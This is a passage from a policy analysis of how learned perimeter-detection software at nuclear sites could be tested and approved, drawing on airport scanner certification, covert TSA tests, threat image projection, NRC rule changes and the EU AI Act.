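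That result applies to one exact configuration. ECAC (2025) separately lists versions 9.04 and 9.07 of the detection algorithm in one Analogic cabin baggage scanner, and lists version 9.07 again with a different tray and a revised operating procedure. For metal detectors, it also records the sensitivity setting.

The type of change determines how much testing the manufacturer has to repeat. Laboratory charges come on top of ECAC's fees.

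| Change | Test required | ECAC fee, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New hardware | Full test of the system | €4,880 |
| New detection software on the same hardware | Replay of raw data from the earlier full test | €3,253 |
| Change that does not affect detection | Review of documents, or a check of critical parts | €1,627 or €4,880 |

European laboratories therefore already use the kind of replay suggested earlier for updates to perimeter software. ECAC warns that missing data or errors in the simulator may affect the results. Testing many versions on the same recordings also raises the chance that a poor one passes by luck. If a manufacturer submits ten poor versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Similar versions would tend to fail together, which lowers the figure, but a testing body should still limit the number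 of attempts or add new recordings.

A European result remains valid until the standard becomes obsolete, however worn a particular machine may be. It covers detection, not resistance to hackers. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), which brings together the EU's cybersecurity authorities, assessed the risks of detection equipment and found no common European approach to evaluating cybersecurity.

### Certified machines at airports

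In 2015 and 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security took some explosives trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners out of airports and tested them in the laboratory. GAO reports that some of each type no longer met the requirements for detection, false alarms or both. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance.

Routine calibration had not revealed the problem. To calibrate a checked baggage scanner, for example, staff run a kit of objects with known densities through it and confirm they appear correctly on the screen. This shows that the scanner works, but not that it still detects explosives at the required rate. At Y-12, testers had similarly checked only that a security device was sending a signal, and did not know it had failed.

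The TSA cannot test with live explosives at airports, so it now checks parts of the detection process, such as image quality, and plans to review each type of machine every two or three years. In February 2026 it told GAO that it had run an image-quality test on body scanners and developed a test plan for CT scanners. GAO had not yet assessed the results and considered its 2019 recommendation only partly addressed. An image-quality test can clearly reveal a problem with a machine, but it does not prove that the software interprets images correctly.

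False alarm rates can also differ from laboratory results. The National Academies noted that the TSA knew the rates for CT baggage scanners could be substantially higher at airports than in certification. Passengers' luggage varies more than any set of test bags. The TSA also has to weigh better detection against delays. In 2016 it installed an algorithm for a specific threat on a limited number of body scanners, then stopped the rollout after testing the algorithm's effect on operations. GAO found no record of how officials had weighed the security benefit against the disruption.

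### The 2015 covert tests

In June 2015, ABC News, citing officials briefed on the results, reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). Government officials confirmed the figures, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). The official count has never been public, because the DHS OIG's summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), treats the number of tests and the results as classified or sensitive.

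According to the summary, the department's Office of Inspector General set out to test the body scanners, their automated target recognition software, and the screeners. The software draws a box on a generic outline of a body wherever it detects an anomaly, and an officer then has to find the cause.

Inspector General Roth (2015) testified in *TSA* that the testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training" and that they tested eight airports. News reports described "red teams" at dozens of airports, but Roth's account is the better source. It also makes the results more troubling. In 2013 the head of the TSA had defended an earlier failure by comparing red teams to "super terrorists" who knew the agency's procedures exactly, and that defence is hard to make for ordinary auditors.

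Roth blamed the technology, the TSA's procedures and human error, but the public record does not show how much each contributed. The checkpoint's overall detection rate is not enough to separate these causes. Suppose, to simplify, that officers find an item only after the scanner has flagged it. The checkpoint then stops 4.5% of items whether the scanner flags 90% and officers find 5% of those, or the scanner flags 5% and officers find 90% of those. That rate is close to the reported 3 in 70, but the checkpoint would need better searches in the first case and a better scanner in the second.

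ABC News described one attempt in which a metal detector raised an alarm, but the officer who searched the tester missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The machine worked correctly, so this was a failure of the search. A procedural failure can occur even when the machine and the officer both do what is required, because the rules themselves may leave a gap. Roth said his team had found whole layers of security missing.

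Covert testers continued to find weaknesses after 2015. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) identified vulnerabilities in both the equipment and the screeners' performance. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (March 2026) describes a classified audit in which investigators questioned whether scanners could detect threats in footwear well enough to let passengers keep their shoes on, a policy introduced in 2025. A change in procedure can therefore weaken a checkpoint even if its machines stay the same.

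The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. The agency had not formally responded nearly five months after the final report. Covert tests are of little use if the people who could fix a weakness are not allowed to know about it.

### Threat image projection

Covert tests are too infrequent to measure each screener's performance. Threat image projection (TIP) provides many more results by inserting a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real bag. The system records whether the screener reports the threat and then reveals that it was artificial. TIP also makes screeners see threats more often, which should help them notice real ones.

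For a long time it was unclear whether screeners' scores for detecting inserted threat images measured anything useful. In one study, screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic, so they might have learned to spot the insertion instead of the weapon. The strongest evidence that the scores are useful comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 1.2 million inserted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted a threat into 2.9% of images. The scores predicted how screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

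The study also measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners and not chance. With about 100 inserted threats per screener, reliability reached 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten on average. A standard formula predicts how it rises when the number of images grows by a factor k:

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

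It takes about 170 images to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining.

TIP has also helped researchers study fatigue. EU rules limit continuous inspection of X-ray images to 20 minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a four-month field study with sessions of up to an hour. Again, detection fell over time only when screeners had many images to analyse per minute. This suggests that a storm with hundreds of alarms may tire alarm station operators more than a long quiet shift, though a quiet shift brings other problems that baggage screeners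 do not have.

TIP measures the screener, not the scanner, because the system inserts the threat into the image. The machines in the 2025 study also had no automatic explosives detection, so the results do not show how well screeners find a threat that detection software has failed to mark, which is where automation bias would matter most.

### What would work at a nuclear site

A baggage scanner examines each bag inside a closed tunnel, at a known distance and with its own X-rays. Machines of the same model should produce much the same image anywhere, so one laboratory test can serve hundreds of airports. Each perimeter camera, however, views a different background, and it has to work in fog, snow and low sun. If ECAC's rule for trays applied to perimeter cameras, 20 cameras mounted at different heights and angles would count as 20 configurations.

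A laboratory could still do part of the work for many sites. Suppose testers want to try 100 combinations of posture, clothing and light, three times each, to find where a detector is weakest. Repeating this at ten sites would take 3,000 test crossings. One laboratory could do it in 300 and tell the sites which combinations to repeat at their own fences. Each site would also need enough local crossings to support its own detection rate.

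For a nuclear site's path analysis, a certificate with measured results would be more useful than a simple pass. The *Final Report Summary* of HECTOS, a European project on certifying security products, proposes schemes of both kinds. A site could use measured detection rates for an intruder crawling at night or walking in rain, but it could not tell from a pass which rate was lower. A scheme that reports such results would need new institutions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) notes that Europe has no harmonised performance requirements or test methods for detection equipment outside aviation.

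As the central buyer, the TSA can also refuse to buy a machine that fails, and a manufacturer has a large market to gain by passing. No single reactor owner has that leverage, because nuclear operators buy smaller quantities separately. Unless they agree to require the same test, a manufacturer may have little reason to pay for it.

Independent testing would be worth copying even without a central buyer. Sandia helped develop DMA and ran most of its published trials, whereas airport laboratories keep manufacturers away during the test. A set of recordings withheld from developers would prevent them from tuning their software to the answers, as the private i-LIDS footage did. But developers need enough information to correct faults. ECAC's coded debriefings may be a compromise, because manufacturers learn how well their machines performed without learning what the threats were.

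Of the airport certification practices, version control transfers most easily to nuclear sites. A site could record the camera, lens, position, software, weights and thresholds for each approved configuration, and should also record the operating procedure, as ECAC does. Letting a classifier dismiss alarms that it previously only labelled should therefore require a new approval, even if the code is unchanged.

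TIP would take longer to produce results at an alarm station. At the earlier rate of one test a day shared among ten operators, each would need about 2.7 years to reach 100 tests. A site could get results sooner by running many more tests in training sessions. The artificial figures would also need to look realistic, or operators might learn to recognise the editing.

Nuclear sites can test their equipment more directly after installation than airports can. The TSA cannot bring live explosives into a terminal, so it relies on indirect measures such as image quality. A nuclear site's weekly crossings test the installed system itself. Covert tests need more care at a nuclear site than at an airport because the guards are armed. A few people outside the alarm station would have to know about the test and be able to stop the response, while the operators judge the alarm without advance warning.

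## How regulators would approve a learned security system

The NRC approves each reactor's security plan, which describes how the site will meet the regulations, and later inspects the site. An aviation authority, by contrast, approves a type of scanner, which any airport can then install. The NRC's physical security rules do not appear to contain provisions for learned components. An operator who wanted to use such a component would have to fit it into rules written for fences, fixed sensors and guards.

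### Binding rules and advice

Regulations and NRC-approved site security plans are binding, but regulatory guides are only advice. Under the draft revision of Regulatory Guide 5.44, NRC staff will accept other methods that provide a sufficient basis for granting a licence. The thirty-crossing test therefore binds a site only if the site commits to it in its security plan. An operator could propose a different test for a neural network, but would have to persuade the staff that the results support the same conclusion.

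The regulation that applies depends on the licence. All the large commercial reactors operating in the United States follow section 73.55, which lists many things a site must have. Part 53, a newer licensing route that the NRC completed in March 2026, is meant to suit a wider range of designs. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* lists graded security requirements among the rule's features. An applicant under Part 53 may follow section 73.55 or choose section 73.100, which mainly states what the protection must achieve and lets the applicant choose how to achieve it.

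The choice may make little difference to how a site tests its perimeter. According to Horowitz, the guide for Part 53 plants refers to Regulatory Guide 5.44, so the goals for sensing and nuisance alarms are the same under both routes.

### What a reactor using DMA would need

Horowitz's slides summarise Sandia's topical report on DMA. A topical report covers a technical subject that concerns many sites, and if the NRC accepts it, applicants can cite it instead of repeating the whole argument. Horowitz concludes that DMA could perform detection and assessment at a commercial reactor, but that a site following section 73.55 would need performance tests and several exemptions or alternatives. An exemption releases the site from a requirement, while an alternative replaces a required measure with another that protects at least as well.

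| Current requirement | What a site would need if it used DMA and removed part of the perimeter |
|---|---|
| A clear isolation zone on both sides of the barrier | An exemption, if the site removes the zone |
| A barrier that directs people and vehicles to the gates | Depends on the design, but one fence can do this |
| Vehicle barriers that staff check regularly | The barriers remain, and the site must show how it will detect tampering |
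| Entry checks at or outside the barrier | Nothing more with one fence, but an exemption and an alternative with none |
| A bullet-resisting position for the officer who controls the last entry check | Nothing more with one barrier |
| Search and admission of people and vehicles | Evidence that the site can control the gates and detect unauthorised entry there |
| Rules for visitors and escorts | An alternative |

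Most of these needs come from removing fences and cleared ground, not from the algorithm. A site that added DMA to a conventional double fence would avoid most of them, although Horowitz lists a possible need for an exemption or alternative when DMA takes over detection and assessment. The site would also give up most of the estimated 40% saving.

Assessing alarms raises a difficulty that is not in the table. Regulatory Guide 5.44 describes two acceptable methods, fixed cameras aimed across the intruder's path and guards at fixed posts. The cameras should also show the operator what happened just before the alarm. In Sandia's low-cost design, a movable camera turns towards the intruder only after the alarm, so it may have no earlier picture of that spot. A site could add fixed cameras and lose some of the saving. It could also argue that following the intruder live is worth more than a recording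 of the previous few seconds, and test whether operators assess alarms as accurately as they do with fixed cameras.

Horowitz suggests starting pre-installation tests with a single zone. The testers would set the paths, speeds and ways of crossing, record every nuisance and false alarm, and account for different times of day and weather. The methods come from an NRC technical handbook, NUREG-1959, which does not cover novel systems. Horowitz's analysis also covers only a basic installation on land, so a plant protecting a cooling-water intake would need further analysis.

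Exemptions have become quicker to obtain. The National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* reports that since 29 April 2026 the NRC has been able to approve exemptions from physical security and cybersecurity requirements without an environmental assessment. The site still has to make the same technical case.

### Independent tests and outside review

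The NRC's February 2023 draft revision of Regulatory Guide 5.44 gives minimum specifications for six kinds of sensor: microwave, electric field, buried cable, infrared beam, taut wire and fibre optic. According to a short passage that Horowitz quotes, some other systems in development may become acceptable once they are complete, but the licensee and "a qualified independent agent (such as a national laboratory)" would have to test them before the NRC considers them.

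This test would be awkward for DMA because Sandia, a national laboratory, helped to develop the algorithm. Another laboratory could run the trials, which would be more convincing than a repeat by the developer. Under the draft, the system should also be finished, but the commercial version of DMA is not due until September 2028.

The revision of the guide is late. In its 2020 review, the NRC estimated that the revision would take about a fifth of one person's working year, and planned to publish a draft for comment by the end of 2021. It warned that until then licensees might be unsure which tests the staff would accept for newer sensors. The draft came out more than a year after that deadline, and in April 2026 Horowitz still described the final version as forthcoming. The revision may need more work before it is final, because it is meant to bring the guide into line with section 73.55,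 which the NRC now proposes to rewrite.

Reactor safety also has a layer of outside review that security lacks. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts, advises the NRC on reactor designs, but its reviews do not cover physical security, according to an NRC notice of November 2026 reported in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee might therefore review a neural network that controlled a coolant pump, but it would not review one that dismissed perimeter alarms.

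Approval for safety use would be little evidence that a system is fit for security use, and vice versa. A safety case mostly estimates how often a component will fail by chance or under unusual conditions, whereas a security case has to assume that someone will look for the conditions in which it fails and then create them.

### What the NRC proposed in June 2026

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed replacing many detailed security requirements with statements of what a site must achieve. President Trump had ordered the agency in May 2025 to revise its regulations, including those on reactor security. Sites would still have to detect, assess, interrupt and neutralise an adversary, but would have more freedom in how to do so.

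| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation zones | Required | Optional advice in a guide |
| Lighting for surveillance | A set level, 0.2 foot-candles | Any technology that lets the site detect and assess at all times |
| Armed responders | At least ten | A number that the site determines |
| Review of the security programme | Every 24 months | At intervals based on risk |
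| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each shift member's part in a full mock attack | Once a year | Once every three years |

The change to isolation zones would remove the clearest obstacle to Sandia's cheaper perimeter, because a site would no longer need an exemption to operate without an isolation zone. The change to lighting would help any system based on thermal cameras, radar or lidar, which work without visible light. The NRC's list of areas with new voluntary alternatives covers the security organisation, bullet-resistant barriers, performance evaluation, physical barriers and response, but not alarm stations.

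For a new reactor, the NRC would assess the proposed measures when it reviewed the security plan. If an existing reactor changed its methods to take advantage of the new rule, the NRC would check the changes through inspection, so an inspector might see a learned filter only after the site had begun to rely on it. That arrangement is reasonable for a new lamp, whose brightness anyone can measure, but much less suitable for software whose worst errors leave no trace at the alarm station.

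Some small reactors might not need a perimeter system. Under the proposal, a site would analyse whether an adversary within the design basis threat could damage enough equipment to cause a radioactive release above set dose limits. If the adversary could not do so, even with no alarms, operators or guards to stop him, the site would be exempt from most of section 73.55, but not from the cybersecurity rule. Small reactors are the plants most likely to qualify, and developers promote sensor fusion partly as a way to make them cheaper to protect.

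The proposal would also let sites replace numbered badges with another personnel identification system. This could allow face recognition, but without a badge the system would have to compare each worker's face with every enrolled face, which makes a false match far more likely. A site without badges would need a much stricter match threshold or another way for workers to state who they are.

The NRC estimates that the whole rule would save $561 million over 30 years at a 7% discount rate, or $1.01 billion at 3%. The two figures differ only in the discount rate, so the range does not show how uncertain the savings are. More than 99% of the savings would go to industry. The total also covers changes to drug testing, spent fuel storage and the handling of classified information, so it cannot be used to estimate the value of better sensors.

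Public comments on the proposed security rule closed on 27 July. Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* reports that the president's order gave the NRC 18 months to finish its rules, so they are due by 23 November 2026. No final security rule appears to have been published by mid-November. The final text may differ from the proposal. When the NRC published its final rule on licensing hearings on 3 November, it dropped some of the limits it had first proposed, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

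### The case for the proposal and the objections

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Nieh, as saying that the current rules reflect old threats and technologies. That is a fair description of the lighting rule, which requires a fixed brightness. This helps people relying on eyesight, but a site with good thermal cameras might detect more intruders with the lights off.

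The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that advances in detection have "significantly reduced, or eliminated" the need for clear ground around the fence. The public evidence for this is thin, because Sandia's published recordings from open ground are brief and DMA missed some requirements at D.C. Cook. Clear ground also helps operators assess alarms, because nothing blocks the camera's view. The Commission's proposal would still require each site to meet the performance standard, so security would depend on how demanding the tests are.

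The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, is the main public critic, and argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the real purpose of the proposed changes is to let owners spend less on security. The group objects that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radioactivity than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and that a plant could dismiss its armed responders and rely on the police. But it welcomes stricter protection for certain fuels that a terrorist might use in a weapon.

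A plant that wanted to rely solely on outside forces would first need the Commission's approval, a safeguard the group's statement omits. But the objection also matters for detection. In the earlier example, an alarm at the fence left the guards 390 seconds to interrupt the intruder. Police who took ten minutes would arrive too late after any alarm on that path, however good the software, unless the site added more delay.

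The critics' concern about testing applies most directly to learned systems. In force-on-force exercises, a mock adversary team attacks a plant and its guards try to stop it. Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that 27 of them failed to stop the attackers. Lyman is the group's director of nuclear power safety, so he is not an independent critic, and the figures predate the stricter rules that followed the 2001 attacks. Even so, nearly half of the tested plants failed a realistic test despite having approved security plans.

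The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will phase out its leading role in these exercises by 2028, after which the plants will lead them while the NRC observes. A plant that had chosen a learned filter would then also lead the main exercise that tests the filter, the operators and the guards together. NRC observers could still notice a weak scenario, but they would need to understand what kinds of attack the software is likely to miss.

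Less frequent exercises would also give staff less practice with each version of the software. If a site updated its filter once a year, an officer who took part in a mock attack every three years could work with three versions between exercises.

### Cybersecurity and restricted information

The NRC's cybersecurity rule, section 73.54, requires reactor licensees to protect the digital systems that support safety, security and emergency preparedness. A filter that controls which alarms reach the operator supports security, so the rule should cover it. Existing plants would stay under this rule. New applicants could instead choose section 73.110, which matches the level of protection to the harm a cyberattack could cause but still covers the systems that physical security depends on.

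The NRC is also revising its cybersecurity guide. The new version would drop about 19% of the recommended controls and let sites count good practices they already follow. Because the guide is advisory, a site could still keep the controls that matter most for learned software, such as restrictions on who can install new weights.

The proposal would move the reporting of cyberattacks from a separate procedure, which no reactor has ever used, into the general procedures for safety and security events. The current requirement covers some events that could have affected a safety or security function, but the proposed cybersecurity section refers only to attacks that did affect one. If someone altered a filter's weights and the site discovered it before the filter hid an alarm, other sites with the same product might never hear of it unless another provision required a report.

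Safeguards information is unclassified but restricted detail about how a site protects itself. Sites may currently store it only on standalone computers, but the proposal would also let authorised people view it over a network if the central system had suitable controls. If recordings of intruders the software missed count as safeguards information, this change could help an authorised developer find the fault without taking copies away. However, a breach of the central system could expose far more information at once than a breach of one standalone computer.

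Complying with all of these rules would not show that the software classifies images correctly. An intruder in patterned clothing can defeat a classifier without touching a computer, so a site could comply fully with the cybersecurity rule and still have software that filters him out.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, and the duties it imposes depend on what an AI system is for. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It is unclear whether that exclusion covers perimeter software that a private company runs at a civil reactor.

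The Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Their suppliers will have to manage the quality of training data, keep technical records, build in logging and human oversight, and test for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Software that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour is on the high-risk list, so an insider detection system like the one in the Texas trial would probably count as high-risk. Remote biometric identification is also on the list, but it does not include a face reader that only confirms that a worker is the owner of his badge. The duties protect the public and the workforce from harmful or unreliable AI, but they include no required probability of detecting an intruder, so a supplier could fulfil them all without meeting a nuclear regulator's goal.

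### What an approval file would contain

A US operator could assemble one file for a learned component and refer to it in the security plan. Current rules already require some of the file's contents, but mostly in general terms that apply to any security equipment.

| Part of the file | What it would record | Do existing US rules require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use | The task, the cameras, the conditions, and whether the software may dismiss alarms | Partly, because the plan must explain how the site meets the rules |
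| Data record | The origin of the model, its training pictures and their labels | Apparently not |
| Test evidence | Results for each way of crossing, in bad conditions and against informed attackers | Partly, because sites must test equipment, but the number of crossings is advice |
| Change control | Which changes call for which tests, and who approves them | Partly, because sites must evaluate changes, but not specifically for retraining |
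| Monitoring | Trends in alarms, missed tests and samples of suppressed alarms | Partly, because sites must test regularly, but not sample what a filter hides |
| Fallback | How the site will protect the zone if the software fails | Yes, in general terms |

The software's intended use determines how much evidence the rest of the file needs. If the software can dismiss an alarm, the file should give the share of intruders whose alarms it dismisses, for each method of crossing the perimeter. The NRC should see those results before the site switches the function on.

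The data record is the largest gap. Without it, a site cannot check for shared networks or reused test recordings. A supplier may refuse to disclose its sources to every customer, but it could give the record to an independent laboratory, which would run both checks and tell each site the results.

The operator and the NRC could agree in advance how to treat each kind of update. A security fix that doesn't change the model's weights might need only testing against recorded perimeter crossings. An update that changes the weights would also need new crossings in the hardest conditions. Without such an agreement, a site might put off a useful security fix because nobody knew how much testing it required.

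When equipment fails, a site must provide equivalent protection until it has made the repair. It needs to plan this fallback carefully, because operators cannot always take over from a failed system. If a filter on ordinary fence sensors fails, they can go back to assessing every alarm themselves. That would be impossible with DMA, because the radar and video analytics together produced about 1.6 nuisance alarms a second in Sandia's 28-hour desert test.

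If the software failed, guards at fixed posts would be the obvious substitute, since Regulatory Guide 5.44 already accepts them for assessment. But the guide expects each guard to watch in only one direction, so the square site with 16 zones in the earlier example would need about 16 guards at once if each watched one zone. The current rule requires a minimum of only ten armed responders for a whole plant, and the proposed rule would remove that minimum. A site that planned to save money on both its fences and its guards would therefore have to show how it would supply those 16 guards when the software failed.
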